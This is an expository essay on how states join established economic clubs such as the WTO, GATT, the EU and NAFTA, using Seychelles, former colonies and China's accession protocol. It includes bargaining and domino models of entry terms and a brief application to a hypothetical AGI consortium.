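# Terms of entry for states that join dominant economic clubs late

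## How states join an international club after it has been founded

Accession is the voluntary process by which a state joins an international organisation or treaty that other states have already set up. No government has to apply to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements, or to the European Union, and a government that dislikes the terms can walk away, but states keep applying. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), began in 1948 with 23 countries, according to Davis and Wilf's *Joining the Club* (2017). The WTO replaced it in 1995 with 128 original members, and the WTO's database of accession commitments lists 38 more that have joined since. Members accounted for 87 per cent of world trade in 1995 and for over 98 per cent by 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Thirty years of WTO accessions* (2025).

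Brazil and India entered GATT in 1948 while remaining "staunchly protectionist", in Davis and Wilf's words. A state that applies today to GATT's successor, the WTO, can expect years of questions about its laws and may have to make promises that no founder made. In *The WTO Accession Process*, Grammling (2009) described accession as often lengthy, complex and burdensome, yet counted 25 countries that had completed it since 1995 and another 29 that were going through it.

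An incumbent is a state that already belongs to a club when another state applies. A founding member helped write the club's first rules, while a latecomer joined after they were set and had no part in setting them. Accession terms are everything a state must promise, change or pay to get in. A state's outside option is how well it would do if it stayed out of the club as the club now stands. This can get worse even if the outsider does nothing. Most countries were outside GATT in 1948, but today nearly all of an outsider's trading partners have promised each other better treatment than they owe it. A state that accepts its accession terms therefore prefers them to its present outside option, but it may still be worse off than if the club had never been founded.

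### An ordinary accession to the WTO

Article XII of the agreement that created the WTO allows any state, or any customs territory that controls its own trade policy, to join "on terms to be agreed". Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, points out that the article does not limit those terms. The terms therefore depend on the negotiation. The case of Seychelles, a small island state in the Indian Ocean, gives a reasonable idea of how such negotiations work.

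Seychelles applied to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. On 11 July of that year, according to the WTO's *Seychelles* page, the members set up a working party, the group that examines an applicant and negotiates its terms. Any member may join a working party. Some have had a handful of participants, and Russia's had about 50. The applicant then submits a memorandum describing its whole foreign trade regime, as Seychelles did in early 1996, and the members send written questions about it. The questions can continue for many years. Uzbekistan applied in December 1994 and resumed talks in 2020 after a 15-year pause. Its working party held a 13th meeting in July 2026, and more than 150 further written questions followed, according to the Uzbek news agency UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026).

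Alongside the working party, the applicant holds separate talks on market access with each member that asks for them. Much of the bargaining is over tariff bindings, which are legal ceilings on the tariffs a state may charge on each product. The tariffs it applies may be lower. Cambodia's ceilings average 19.3 per cent, for instance, while the tariffs it applies average 9.4 per cent, according to WTO, ITC and UNCTAD's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025). Cambodia could therefore at most roughly double its average tariff without breaking its commitments.

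A concession that an applicant makes in a bilateral deal with one WTO member must go to all of them, because members owe one another most-favoured-nation treatment. If an applicant promises one member a tariff ceiling of 20 per cent on tractors and another member a ceiling of 10 per cent, the ceiling for everybody is 10 per cent. Seychelles concluded eight agreements on goods and nine on services, as Barakatt (2014) noted in *Seychelles Completes Accession Negotiations for Admission to the WTO*, and the results applied to all 160 members. Ethiopia is at this stage now, with 11 agreements signed out of 17 negotiations opened, according to a WTO (2026) report on its November working party meeting. Once it has all the agreements, the WTO's secretariat will merge them into one schedule for goods and one for services, and the members that signed will check the result.

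The working party meanwhile drafts a report on the applicant's laws. Some paragraphs contain commitments, which become binding when they are incorporated into the protocol of accession, the treaty that admits the new member. An applicant often has to pass legislation before the members will conclude the negotiations. The WTO (2026) reported, after a visit by the working party's chair in November, that unfinished laws and the permitted level of farm support are the main obstacles to Uzbekistan's accession, although most of its bilateral deals are complete.

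The final package consists of the working party's report, the schedules, a draft decision and the protocol, according to a description of the Seychelles terms by tralac, a trade law centre. Under the written rules, two thirds of the members can approve it. In practice, both the working party and the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, act by consensus, so a package passes only if no member objects, according to the archived guide *WTO Accessions*. The Seychelles working party finished on 17 October 2014 and the General Council approved the terms on 10 December, according to tralac's *General Council approves Seychelles’ WTO membership, only ratification left*. The Seychelles parliament still had to ratify the terms, and membership began 30 days after the government notified the WTO of the ratification. Seychelles became the 161st member on 26 April 2015 (the date given in MCCI's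 *Seychelles*), about twenty years after it applied.

Published figures for the average tariff ceiling disagree. The European Commission (2014) put it at 26.8 per cent for farm products and 10.5 per cent for industrial goods, while MCCI gives 16.9 per cent for farm products and 8.3 per cent for everything else. The Commission thought the levels reasonable for such a small and vulnerable economy, so the procedure need not produce harsh terms. But it does let every existing member ask for them, because any member can sit in the working party and hold up the result, and nothing in Article XII rules out a demand.

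### What founders did not have to promise

Qin divides a WTO member's obligations into two kinds. Market-access obligations are promises about particular goods and services, and they differ from country to country. Rule obligations concern how a government conducts its trade policy, such as its use of subsidies or licences, and are in principle the same for all members.

There is a decent argument for requiring latecomers to open their markets somewhat as a condition of joining. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a new member receives on its first day all the tariff cuts that the incumbents have traded with each other over decades. Without what Qin calls a "ticket of entry", the newcomer would get these cuts without giving anything in return.

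Extra rules are harder to justify. A WTO-plus obligation is a commitment by a new member that exceeds what the general agreements require of all members. Of the 15 governments other than China that had joined after the WTO's founding when Qin wrote, 14 had promised to join the Agreement on Government Procurement, which is optional for existing members, or to start negotiating to do so. China's protocol went much further. Some WTO members objected that such demands were an abuse of economic power and risked creating two classes of member. Others answered that incumbents were also still adding to their commitments, so some reciprocity was appropriate. That argument works reasonably well for tariffs, but less well for an agreement that many incumbents had themselves declined to sign.

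A concession can also benefit the government that makes it. Ethiopia's trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, told the November 2026 meeting that membership would be "an international, legally binding anchor for our reforms". A government that wants to stop its successors from undoing its policies may welcome an obligation that an outside observer would count as a loss. Accession terms are hard to evaluate because a promise that burdens one applicant may be part of the attraction for another.

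### The older route for former colonies

About half of GATT's members never negotiated their entry. Article XXVI:5(c) covered colonies and other dependent territories for which a member had already accepted the agreement. Once such a territory had full control of its trade policy and the colonial power had declared this, it became a member in its own right, without tariff talks or a vote. After 1963, GATT's Executive Secretary certified that a new state met the conditions, and the other members took note and welcomed it. Of the 128 members on 1 January 1995, 63 had joined this way, according to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*.

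A former colony could join GATT easily, but it took on the terms that the colonial power had accepted on its behalf. Britain extended GATT to Jamaica with effect from 1 August 1962, and Jamaica became independent five days later. A GATT panel held in 1971 that Jamaica had acquired Britain's rights and obligations for the island, including a base date of April 1947 for the tariff preferences it could keep.

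Cambodia refused the offer. In 1958 it asked for ordinary accession under Article XXXIII because it did not want to inherit the tariff schedule that France had drawn up for Indo-China, according to the WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession*. It negotiated its own schedule, and the other parties approved the terms in 1962, but Cambodia never signed them.

Ordinary accession under GATT already left much to the existing members' discretion. The original text of 1947 required every party to consent to a new member. An amendment of April 1948 lowered this to two thirds, though the later habit of deciding by consensus has in effect restored the single-member veto. Members treated two similar applications differently. Newly independent Bangladesh applied in 1972 and offered to keep the tariff bindings that had applied before independence, and the parties admitted it without the usual working party. Slovenia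 made much the same offer in 1992, after leaving Yugoslavia, but several delegations refused to admit it without negotiations. It had to accept a working party and joined only in October 1994.

In one respect, GATT treated latecomers much like founding members. Founders had to apply much of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed, and states that joined later generally got the same exemption for laws in force at the date of their own accession protocol. The WTO ended this exemption for everybody in 1995.

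The WTO's creation also ended the route that let former colonies join GATT on a certificate. The WTO's *Appendix* to its GATT index lists twelve states, all once colonies or dependencies, that were entitled to use this route but were still applying GATT informally on 1 January 1995 without having become parties. Six of them (Cambodia, Cape Verde, Comoros, Seychelles, Tonga and Yemen) have since gone through full WTO accession. Seychelles, independent since 1976, left the easier certificate route unused for about eighteen years and then took about twenty to complete WTO accession. Solomon Islands joined GATT in time, on 28 December 1994, four days before the WTO came into being.

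The difference is still visible in tariff schedules. Burundi has tariff ceilings on only 22.3 per cent of product categories and Benin on 38.7 per cent, according to the WTO, ITC and UNCTAD. *Article XXVI-6*, part of an older GATT index, lists both among the former colonies that entered without negotiating. Cambodia and Comoros, which negotiated with the WTO, have ceilings on 100 per cent. Cuba, a party to GATT from its first day, has them on 32.5 per cent. These numbers are only a rough guide to the terms of entry, because later rounds of talks changed many schedules, and Gabon, which also entered by the colonial route, now has ceilings on everything. Still, full coverage has been close to a standard demand on states that joined after 1995, and earlier members did not have to meet it to join.

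### How the European Union differs

An applicant to the European Union bargains over much less than an applicant to the WTO. It must adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law, before it joins, so the talks are mainly about when and how it will comply, and only marginally about which rules it must accept. The Union relies on conditionality, offering membership or its benefits only after the candidate has made specified changes. Every member state has to agree to admit the newcomer and then ratify the accession treaty, which gives each a legal veto, while in the WTO the veto rests on custom. A new EU member also gets votes in institutions that go on making binding law, whereas a new WTO member gets a seat in a body that seldom changes its rules.

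### Joining, paying and changing the rules

Whether a state joins, what it concedes to get in, and whether it later changes the rules are separate questions that need separate evidence. For example, a state might join early because its allies are already members and make very few concessions, or it might hold out for years and then make large concessions for the same membership. Davis and Wilf collected data on when states applied to GATT and the WTO and how long they then negotiated. They observe that earlier studies by Eric Neumayer and Krzysztof Pelc examined the terms of entry but did not ask which states join.

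We can't tell whether a state will go on to change a club's rules from the fact that it joined or the terms it accepted. As a member, a latecomer takes part in decisions made by consensus, including those on the next applicant, so it can obstruct them. Qin notes that a member can reopen its own tariff promises after three years if it negotiates compensation with the members affected, but that amending the WTO's rules is very difficult for anyone. A government that accepts poor terms in the hope of improving the club from within is counting on influence that membership alone does not give it.

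These terms of entry would matter for a consortium to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system, or collection of systems, able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. In the proposed consortium, several governments would jointly own and oversee the development of AGI. No such consortium exists as of December 2026. The case of interest is one in which it has a monopoly on AGI. A state left out at the start would then have a much worse alternative to joining than a state outside the WTO, which can still trade with members, though on less secure terms. The excluded state would have no other supplier and would get access on whatever conditions the members set. By the time it applied, the founders might also have settled who controls the system and how to divide the proceeds, leaving it little to negotiate except the terms of its own admission.

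## Models of why outsiders join and what they pay

Models of accession compare what a state gets before a club exists, outside the club once others have formed it, and inside it. Suppose that a state gets a value of 8, in arbitrary units, before the club exists. Four other states then form the club, and the outsider's value falls to 4, perhaps because its exporters now face higher tariffs than their competitors in the member countries. If it could join without concessions, it would get 9, and its entry would give the four existing members a combined gain of 1.

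If the state makes concessions worth 2 to get in, it ends up with 7. That is 3 more than it would have outside the club, but 1 less than if the club had never existed.

Theorists disagree about which of these comparisons matters. Bond, Ching and Lai (2003), in *The Role of MFN in WTO Accession*, begin with a remark by Long Yongtu, the head of China's delegation, that China's accession to the WTO would be a win for everybody. They think this is close to a tautology, because the applicant applies voluntarily, the members negotiate voluntarily and all of them consent to the result, so all of them must gain. That reasoning holds if the alternative is a failed application. In their model, when talks fail, the members keep low tariffs on each other's goods and charge the outsider whatever discriminatory tariff suits them best. The applicant in the example gains by this measure, since 7 is more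 than 4, but we can't infer from its consent how 7 compares with 8.

### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber's theory, set out most fully in *Ruling the World* (2000), rests on the comparison with the world before the club existed. According to Cafruny's (2001) review of the book, Gruber thought the two main schools of international relations, neoliberalism and neorealism, wrongly assumed that cooperation benefits everyone who takes part. Neoliberalism treats institutions as solutions to shared problems, while neorealism stresses competition for power.

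In Gruber's argument, some states would gain by cooperating with one another even if others stayed out. Once they cooperate, a state that preferred the status quo can no longer have it, because it cannot stop them. It can only choose between joining and being excluded, and it joins if exclusion is worse.

In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, a 2005 chapter, Gruber describes the founders' "go-it-alone power" as a capacity to take the status quo off the list of feasible options. The founders don't have to threaten the outsider or wish it harm, and may not even care whether it joins. In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, Gruber (1999) concludes that a state can rationally join an arrangement while expecting "absolute losses relative to the non-cooperative status quo". This is stronger than the familiar claim that some members gain less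 than others.

The argument holds only if the founders would do well enough without the outsider. If the club were worthless to them without the fifth state, that state could keep its 8 by refusing to join. The same condition explains why a dissatisfied member stays. In *Ruling the World*, the losers stay because many of the winners would go on benefiting without them, so a member that left would return to 4, not 8.

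In the example, membership without concessions is worth 9, so the state's loss comes entirely from its concessions. Gruber's theory also covers a harsher case, in which a state dislikes the club itself. If membership without concessions were worth only 6, the state would still prefer it to staying outside, which is worth 4, but it would end up 2 below where it started.

Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomed Gruber's insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power considerations suggest they should not. But he disagreed with Gruber's explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions and for the decline of balancing, in which states combine against a stronger power. The objection is to how much history the logic of the single outsider explains, not to the logic itself. Numbers like 8, 4 and 7 are possible, but showing that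 they are common takes case evidence. A club that harms several outsiders gives them a reason to combine against it, and the theory has to explain why they sometimes don't.

### Did Mexico lose from NAFTA?

Gruber's main trade example is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States and Canada had signed a free trade agreement in 1988. In June 1990 the American and Mexican presidents, George H. W. Bush and Carlos Salinas, announced that they would pursue a free trade agreement between their countries. Canada entered the talks in February 1991, and NAFTA took effect in 1994.

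Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argues that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into NAFTA, yet they joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked". He argues that the first agreement, between the United States and Canada, made Mexico's existing position untenable. Producers in Canada now had better access to the American market than producers in Mexico, so companies had a new reason to build factories supplying that market in Canada. Mexico could not restore the situation of 1987, but it could ask for similar access.

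Mexico helped negotiate NAFTA and is formally a founding member, but in some ways it resembled a latecomer. *Reform from Without versus Reform from Within* compares it to the central and eastern European states that had to adopt the European Union's acquis, because Mexico had to accept the basic principles and processes of the agreement between the United States and Canada. In the talks, Mexico also gave up developing-country status, which usually brings lighter trade obligations.

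*No Turning Back* (2007) agrees that the US–Canada deal prompted Mexico's request, but explains the concession differently. Mexico was willing to forgo developing-country status because it was trying to lock in ambitious market reforms. If that was the motive, Salinas may have preferred NAFTA to anything Mexico had in 1987, and the US–Canada agreement only showed him that such a deal was possible.

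The order of events fits either reading. Mexico had begun to open its economy in the mid-1980s and joined GATT in 1986, before the United States and Canada signed their free trade agreement, but it asked for its own only afterwards. Public statements don't help much to decide between the readings. In the spring of 1990 Salinas was still denying that he wanted a trade deal with the United States, which looks like the reluctance Gruber describes. But he was already exploring one and feared a backlash at home, so he had a reason to hide any enthusiasm.

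Canada fits Gruber's account better. It already had free trade with the United States and traded little with Mexico, so it had little to gain from a three-way deal. But a separate agreement between the United States and Mexico would have eroded the privileged access that Canada had just obtained. Canadian politicians reasoned that they had to join the negotiations to protect it. They also hoped Canada would eventually profit from Mexican growth, but that benefit was smaller and more distant.

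Economic results cannot easily settle whether Mexico lost. A Wilson Center retrospective on NAFTA reports that direct investment quintupled after the signing. But NAFTA's own effect is hard to isolate, because a currency crisis hit Mexico in 1994, China became a major exporter soon afterwards, and the United States tightened its borders after the attacks of September 2001. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would only compare membership with exclusion. Testing Gruber's claim would require knowing how Mexico would have done if neither NAFTA nor the earlier US-Canada agreement had existed, which nobody can observe.

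Whether Mexico ended up worse off also depends on whose interests are counted. A government can gain from a treaty that harms its opponents or binds a later government that would have chosen otherwise. There is good evidence that Mexico sought a trade agreement because its neighbours had signed one, but much weaker evidence that it ended up worse off than before they signed.

### The price of admission

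Gruber's theory explains why a state may accept a bad offer, but not how bad the offer will be. A simple bargaining model gives an answer. Let V be the value of membership before concessions, O the value of staying outside, g the incumbents' gain from the newcomer's entry and p the concession it makes. Assume that every unit the newcomer concedes is worth one unit to the incumbents. By joining, the newcomer gains V − O − p and the incumbents gain g + p. If the two sides split the total surplus equally, these gains must be the same:

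V − O − p = g + p

and therefore

p = (V − O − g) / 2

If membership is worth 9 to the newcomer (V), staying outside is worth 4 (O), and the club gains 1 from admitting it before any concession (g), the total surplus is 6. An equal split requires the newcomer to make a concession of 2 to the club. The newcomer ends up with 7, and each side gains 3.

The state's original value of 8 does not appear in this formula because neither side can restore it by refusing to agree. If the founding of the club had not harmed the outsider, O would still be 8. The concession would then be (9 − 8 − 1) / 2 = 0, and the state would join and enjoy the full 9. In this example, the whole concession comes from the damage that the founders did to the outsider's alternative to joining.

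If the outside value falls further, to 1, the concession rises to 3.5 and the newcomer ends up with 5.5. Each one-unit fall in the outside value raises the concession by half a unit. With the other numbers unchanged, the newcomer breaks even at an outside value of 6, where it concedes 1 and ends up with the 8 it had originally. If exclusion would leave it with less than 6, it will join and be worse off than it was originally.

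The formula also shows when incumbents should be generous. If they gained 5 from the newcomer's entry, the concession would be zero, and if they gained more, they would have to pay the newcomer to join. Something similar may happen when powerful states set up international organisations. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that powerful states write protections for weaker states into the founding contracts because cooperation without those weaker states is less effective and less legitimate. A small state that applies once the club is working well can't expect the same treatment, because the incumbents need it less.

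An equal split assumes that both sides have similar bargaining skill and patience. If the incumbents can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they can demand almost all of V − O, which is 5 in the example. The newcomer would be left with barely more than the 4 it already has. If its outside value were 1, the incumbents could demand almost 8. A purely self-interested newcomer would accept either demand, though people in laboratory experiments often reject such lopsided offers.

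The incumbents may also demand less because they don't know how well the applicant could do alone. Suppose they think its outside value is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The applicant would accept a demand just under 5 only if its outside value were 4, so that demand would bring the incumbents about 3 on average, counting their gain from entry. It would accept a demand just under 3 in either case, which would bring them about 4. The incumbents would therefore do better with the smaller demand, and an applicant whose outside value was really 4 would end up with about 6. So an applicant may want to appear able to manage well outside.

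### Network effects and dominoes

The outside value in these examples depends on how many other states have joined. A network effect occurs when growth in membership makes belonging more valuable or exclusion more harmful. If a larger club makes membership worth 10 instead of 9, the equal split raises the concession by half a unit but also leaves the newcomer half a unit better off. If a larger club instead makes exclusion worse, the concession rises and the newcomer gets nothing in return.

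In his 1993 domino theory of regionalism, the economist Richard Baldwin used domestic lobbying to explain why so many countries had suddenly asked for trade agreements. Before a trade bloc forms, exporters who want free trade and domestic producers who fear imports may be evenly matched, and the government stays out of any agreement. When some trading partners form a bloc, the country's exporters lose sales to competitors inside it. Because firms tend to lobby harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, these exporters press harder for membership than before, and in some countries this is enough to persuade the government to join. Exporters in the remaining countries then lose sales in a larger market, and they put more pressure on their own governments too.

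Entry can cascade because each new member raises the cost of being excluded. Suppose a club has three founders and each member adds 1 to that cost. Four outsiders dislike membership to different degrees, so A joins only when exclusion costs at least 3, B at 4, C at 5 and D at 8. The three founders impose a cost of 3, so A joins. This raises the cost to 4 and brings in B, which raises it to 5 and brings in C. The club then has six members, but D stays out because exclusion costs it only 6.

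Small differences can change the outcome. If A had been willing to join only once the cost reached 4, nobody would have joined. If the club had started with five founders instead of three, A, B and C would have joined at once, the cost would have risen to 8, and D would have followed. A club's final size may therefore be a poor guide to how attractive membership is in itself.

The cascade also harms the four outsiders as a group, although none of them chooses this outcome and each responds sensibly to what the others do. Compared with the world before the club, each outsider loses 3 when only the three founders are members, for a total of 12. After the cascade, A, B and C have joined and lose 3, 4 and 5, while D, still outside, loses 6, for a total of 18.

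The terms of entry were fixed in that cascade, but if the state from the bargaining example has to negotiate its own, the price depends on when it joins. The table assumes that each member lowers the state's value of staying outside by 1 from the original 8, while the value of membership stays at 9 and the incumbents' gain stays at 1.

| Members when the state applies | Value of staying outside | Concession under an equal split | Value after joining |
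|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

A state that expects others to join should therefore apply early, and if many states reason this way, the expectation alone can cause the rush. The table leaves out a possible benefit of waiting, which is that an outsider can see whether the club works before committing.

Baldwin's theory and Gruber's both start from the harm that a club does to outsiders, but Baldwin's doesn't require the joining country to lose overall. Lobbying by exporters could push a government into an agreement that also benefits its consumers. Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, found that such agreements do spread in this way, but states that join through this domino effect could still gain from joining.

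### What moves the price

Giving each incumbent a veto can make entry more expensive. Suppose that the four incumbents each bargain for themselves and that all five states split the surplus of 6 equally. The applicant then gets 1.2 of the surplus instead of 3, so it ends up with 5.2 and pays 3.8. If the incumbents instead delegate the talks to a single negotiator who claims half the surplus for the group, the price falls back to 2. An applicant may therefore prefer one united delegation to separate governments that can each hold up the deal.

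The WTO's procedure gives every member such a veto in practice, but most-favoured-nation treatment improves the applicant's bargaining position. Bond and colleagues model two members of equal size that bargain with an applicant one after the other. Each member can offer the applicant only the tariff it already charges the other member, so it does not have to cut tariffs for anyone else. The applicant, however, must extend any tariff cut to both members. It therefore loses more from each cut and holds out for more in return. In the model, the applicant gets a larger share of the surplus than either member and does better than it would if all three bargained together.

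In a version of the model without the most-favoured-nation rule on the applicant's side, the applicant becomes the weaker bargainer. The member that negotiates first gets more than the second because more surplus is left to divide. Later members also ignore the harm their deals do to earlier ones, so the resulting tariffs are less efficient. The rule may therefore protect newcomers, even though it looks like a burden because it extends a promise made to one member to all of them.

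The model measures gains from the position of an excluded state, so a WTO applicant can get the largest share of the surplus and still make heavy concessions if exclusion is bad enough. It also allows the parties to make lump-sum payments to each other. Bond and colleagues suggest reading these as concessions on other matters, such as intellectual property or investment rules. But such promises rarely transfer value as efficiently as cash, and the applicant can lose more from them than the members gain. Determining who in fact gives up more requires the statistical studies.

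In the standard model of alternating offers, the two sides take turns proposing how to divide the surplus, and the more patient side gets the larger share. If the applicant discounts the future twice as heavily as the incumbents do, and offers follow one another quickly, it gets a third of the surplus instead of half. In the example, it would pay 3 and end up with 6. A government that has promised its voters membership before an election is in roughly this position. Delay hurts the applicant more if other states join in the meantime, because its outside value falls while it negotiates.

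Some delay is more innocent, because governments need time to gather information. *The Politics of Expertise* (Kennard 2017) models WTO accession as a negotiation in which governments are unsure how formal rules will change the behaviour of states and private firms, and try to find out. The agreement they reach reflects both what they learned and what they wanted from the start, so an outside observer cannot easily tell the two apart. If members demand an extra commitment, they may have discovered a real problem with the applicant's laws, or only seen a chance to ask for more.

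Outsiders could resist by bargaining as a bloc. In the cascade, A is indifferent between joining and staying out when the cost of exclusion is 3. If A stays out, nobody else joins, which saves B 1, C 2 and D 3, so they could easily compensate A for holding out. But the founders can offer A slightly better terms to join, and once A accepts, B no longer has a reason to hold out. The founders may give the first applicants a bargain if this lets them demand more from later ones. A bloc therefore needs some way to stop its members from making separate deals, which is difficult for states that have no club of their own.

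A rival club would help an applicant even if the applicant never joined it. If the state in the example could get 6 from another club, its concession to the first would fall from 2 to 1, and it would end up with the 8 it had at the start. The rival must offer the applicant more than staying outside does, however, so the incumbents can ignore a threat to join a club worth only 3 to the applicant.

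### Why founders may start small

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that founders who want deep cooperation can do better by starting with a few states that want it too and admitting the others later, even if a larger club is more attractive and can extract more from outsiders. They observe that earlier research had concentrated on why states want multilateral cooperation and had neglected what they call its supply, meaning the standards for admission and the order and speed with which members admit candidates.

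Suppose that three states want rules of depth 10, 9 and 8, where a higher number means more demanding obligations, and four others want 5, 4, 3 and 2. If all seven write the rules together and each has a veto, they can agree on no more than 2, because the state that wants 2 will block anything deeper. If the first three write the rules alone, they can agree on 8. They can then admit the others one at a time, on condition that each accepts the existing rules. A state that wanted a depth of 5 at the founding may later accept 8 because its preferences have changed or because staying out has become worse for it than accepting the rules.

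Whether the founders keep their deep rules depends on how the club changes them. If any change needs everyone's consent, the first three members can keep the depth at 8 after the other four have joined. Under simple majority voting they can't, because the median member of the seven wants a depth of 5. Consensus lets a latecomer block new rules but not repeal old ones, which suits founders who already have most of what they want better than those who hope to go further. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines this danger in GATT and the WTO, where consensus could make further cooperation harder with each enlargement, even if a broad membership did no harm at the beginning.

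Starting small matters most for rules that must be the same for every member. Where each state can promise a different amount, as with tariff bindings, an unambitious member doesn't have to hold the others back, so the founders have less reason to keep it out. But a club that starts small with deep rules may have too few members for exclusion to hurt outsiders. In the cascade, all four outsiders joined when there were five founders, but D stayed out when there were three.

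Founders can also misjudge how much control they will keep. Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024), in *The Cooptation Dilemma*, argue that a leading power that builds an order by bringing others in must trade inclusion against control. They use this to explain why the United States now contests the inclusive trade institutions it helped set up and has turned to more exclusive ones. In terms of the bargaining model, a founder that expected to gain from each new entrant may later find that its estimate of g was too high.

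### Entrants that want strict terms

The theories above treat a concession as a loss to the state that makes it, but on a rival theory, some governments apply because the terms are strict. A government that has cut tariffs or privatised industries may worry that its successors will reverse the policy. If it makes the policy a treaty obligation, a successor that wants to undo it has to face complaints and retaliation from foreign governments as well as opposition at home. Investors may then trust the reforms more, which benefits the government straight away. *No Turning Back* attributes this motive to Mexico, and Ethiopia's trade minister gave the same motive for wanting to join the WTO.

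Suppose the government in the first example, whose outside value is 4, places an additional value of 3 on binding its successors. Membership before concessions is then worth 12 to it instead of 9. If the incumbents know this and still insist on an equal split, the concession rises from 2 to 3.5. The government ends up with 8.5, which leaves it better off than before the club existed. A state with no interest in binding its successors, but whose outside value had fallen to 1, would also concede 3.5 and would end up with 5.5. The accession terms alone therefore do not show whether a state joined to bind its successors or because its outside value had fallen.

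Other evidence might separate the two explanations. A government that wants to tie its successors' hands should volunteer for obligations where its reforms are most at risk, largely regardless of how bad exclusion has become. A government that makes concessions in exchange for entry should make them mainly where the incumbents' exporters would gain, concede more as its alternative to joining gets worse, and resist most demands until late in the talks. Slow negotiations could fit either explanation, though, because a reforming government may want to accept a demand but need years to get the legislation past its opponents. Researchers have tried to test the self-commitment explanation with data on new WTO members' commitments.

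The two theories are partly compatible, because the founders' go-it-alone power helps a government use membership to bind its successor. A treaty binds a successor only if leaving would make it worse off. For example, a later government that places no value on the reforms gets 7 from membership after the original concession of 2. It would prefer to go back to 8, but it would get only 4 if it withdrew, so it stays. If withdrawing restored the old situation, the successor would leave, and the original promise would do little to bind it.

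There is a limit to how tightly the terms can bind a later government. If they are so strict that it gets less than 4 from membership, it will do better to withdraw. Gruber (1999), in *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance*, uses similar reasoning to explain why NAFTA has institutions for settling disputes and taking joint decisions. The governments that created it wanted to soften the costs for their domestic successors, who would then have less reason to subvert the agreement. In the 2005 chapter, Gruber applies the argument to the European Monetary System, under which governments kept their exchange rates within agreed limits but could periodically renegotiate the rates. The usual explanation for such loose rules is that the governments that wrote them could not foresee every circumstance. Gruber thinks they may have left room for revision on purpose, because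 a government that can moderate the terms a little is less likely to challenge the whole arrangement.

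## China's terms of entry to the World Trade Organization

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, on terms stricter than those of any earlier entrant. It had some claim to be a founding member, because the Republic of China was one of the 23 original parties to GATT, the WTO's predecessor. After the communists took the mainland in 1949, the Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, withdrew China from GATT with effect from 5 May 1950. Beijing held that the Nationalists had no right to do this, according to Bhala's *Enter the Dragon* (2000).

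In 1986 Beijing asked to resume its old seat in GATT. The major trading powers refused and made it apply as a new member, according to *China and the WTO* (Scott and Wilkinson 2011), which draws on interviews with trade diplomats in Geneva. The old seat might have brought China much easier terms. Cuba, which also had a communist revolution, stayed in GATT and became a founding member of the WTO. It has tariff ceilings on only about a third of product categories, while China has them on every product.

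### A protocol unlike the others

Besides China, 15 governments had joined the WTO by accession protocol when Qin studied the protocols in 2003. The main text of each of their protocols was at most two pages of standard procedural wording. China's has 11 pages and nine annexes, and it incorporates 143 of the 343 paragraphs in the working party's report. The page count exaggerates the difference a little, because the other entrants also made binding promises in their working party reports, but most of those promises confirmed existing rules or gave up transition periods. In Qin's view, China's protocol created a separate set of rules for trade between China and all other members.

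WTO members could impose special terms on China because Article XII of the WTO Agreement sets no limit on the terms of entry. Its open-ended wording comes from the accession article in GATT, where it mattered less because the parties' obligations already differed. Some older laws were exempt, many later side agreements bound only the states that signed them, and Poland, Romania and Hungary had each joined under special rules for planned economies. In 1995 the WTO's founders replaced these arrangements with one set of rules for everybody but kept the old accession clause, which Qin calls a loophole. Members could close it only by amending the WTO Agreement, and the applicants that would benefit have no vote.

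The United States had an unusually large part in writing China's terms. By Bhala's count, about forty members asked China for bilateral deals, but the protocol repeats almost word for word the protocol language in an agreement that China and the United States reached on 15 November 1999. Bilateral talks normally settle market access, while these also produced obligations on conduct that China owes to every member.

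The long negotiation probably made the terms worse for China. Bhala notes that members keep liberalising among themselves while an applicant waits, so they come to regard its earlier offers as inadequate. China first applied to GATT, which dealt mainly with goods. It tried and failed to join before the WTO replaced GATT, and then had to negotiate on services and intellectual property as well.

### What the protocol requires

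Some of the terms are WTO-plus obligations, which go beyond the common rules. Others are WTO-minus terms, which let the other members treat China less favourably than the general agreements allow. The main ones, from the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), are these:

| Term | Type | Effect | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export duties (section 11.3) | Plus | China must abolish them except on 84 listed products | None |
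| Judicial review (2(D)) | Plus | People and firms can take official trade decisions to court | None |
| Investment (7.3) | Plus | China may not make approval depend on local content, technology transfer or similar conditions | None |
| Yearly review (18) | Plus | WTO bodies examine China's compliance nine times | Ten years after accession, or earlier |
| Anti-dumping price comparison (15(a)(ii)) | Minus | Importing members may disregard Chinese prices | 11 December 2016 |
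| Subsidy measurement (15(b)) | Minus | Importing members may use prices from outside China as a benchmark | None |
| Product-specific safeguard (16) | Minus | Members may restrict surging imports from China alone | 11 December 2013 |

The general agreements don't oblige members to abolish export duties. They do require impartial review of many official decisions about trade, but GATT mentions a further appeal to a court only as a possibility, and the services agreement exempts members whose constitutions don't allow tribunals for such review. China has no such exemption and must always offer the choice of going to court and give written reasons for appeal decisions.

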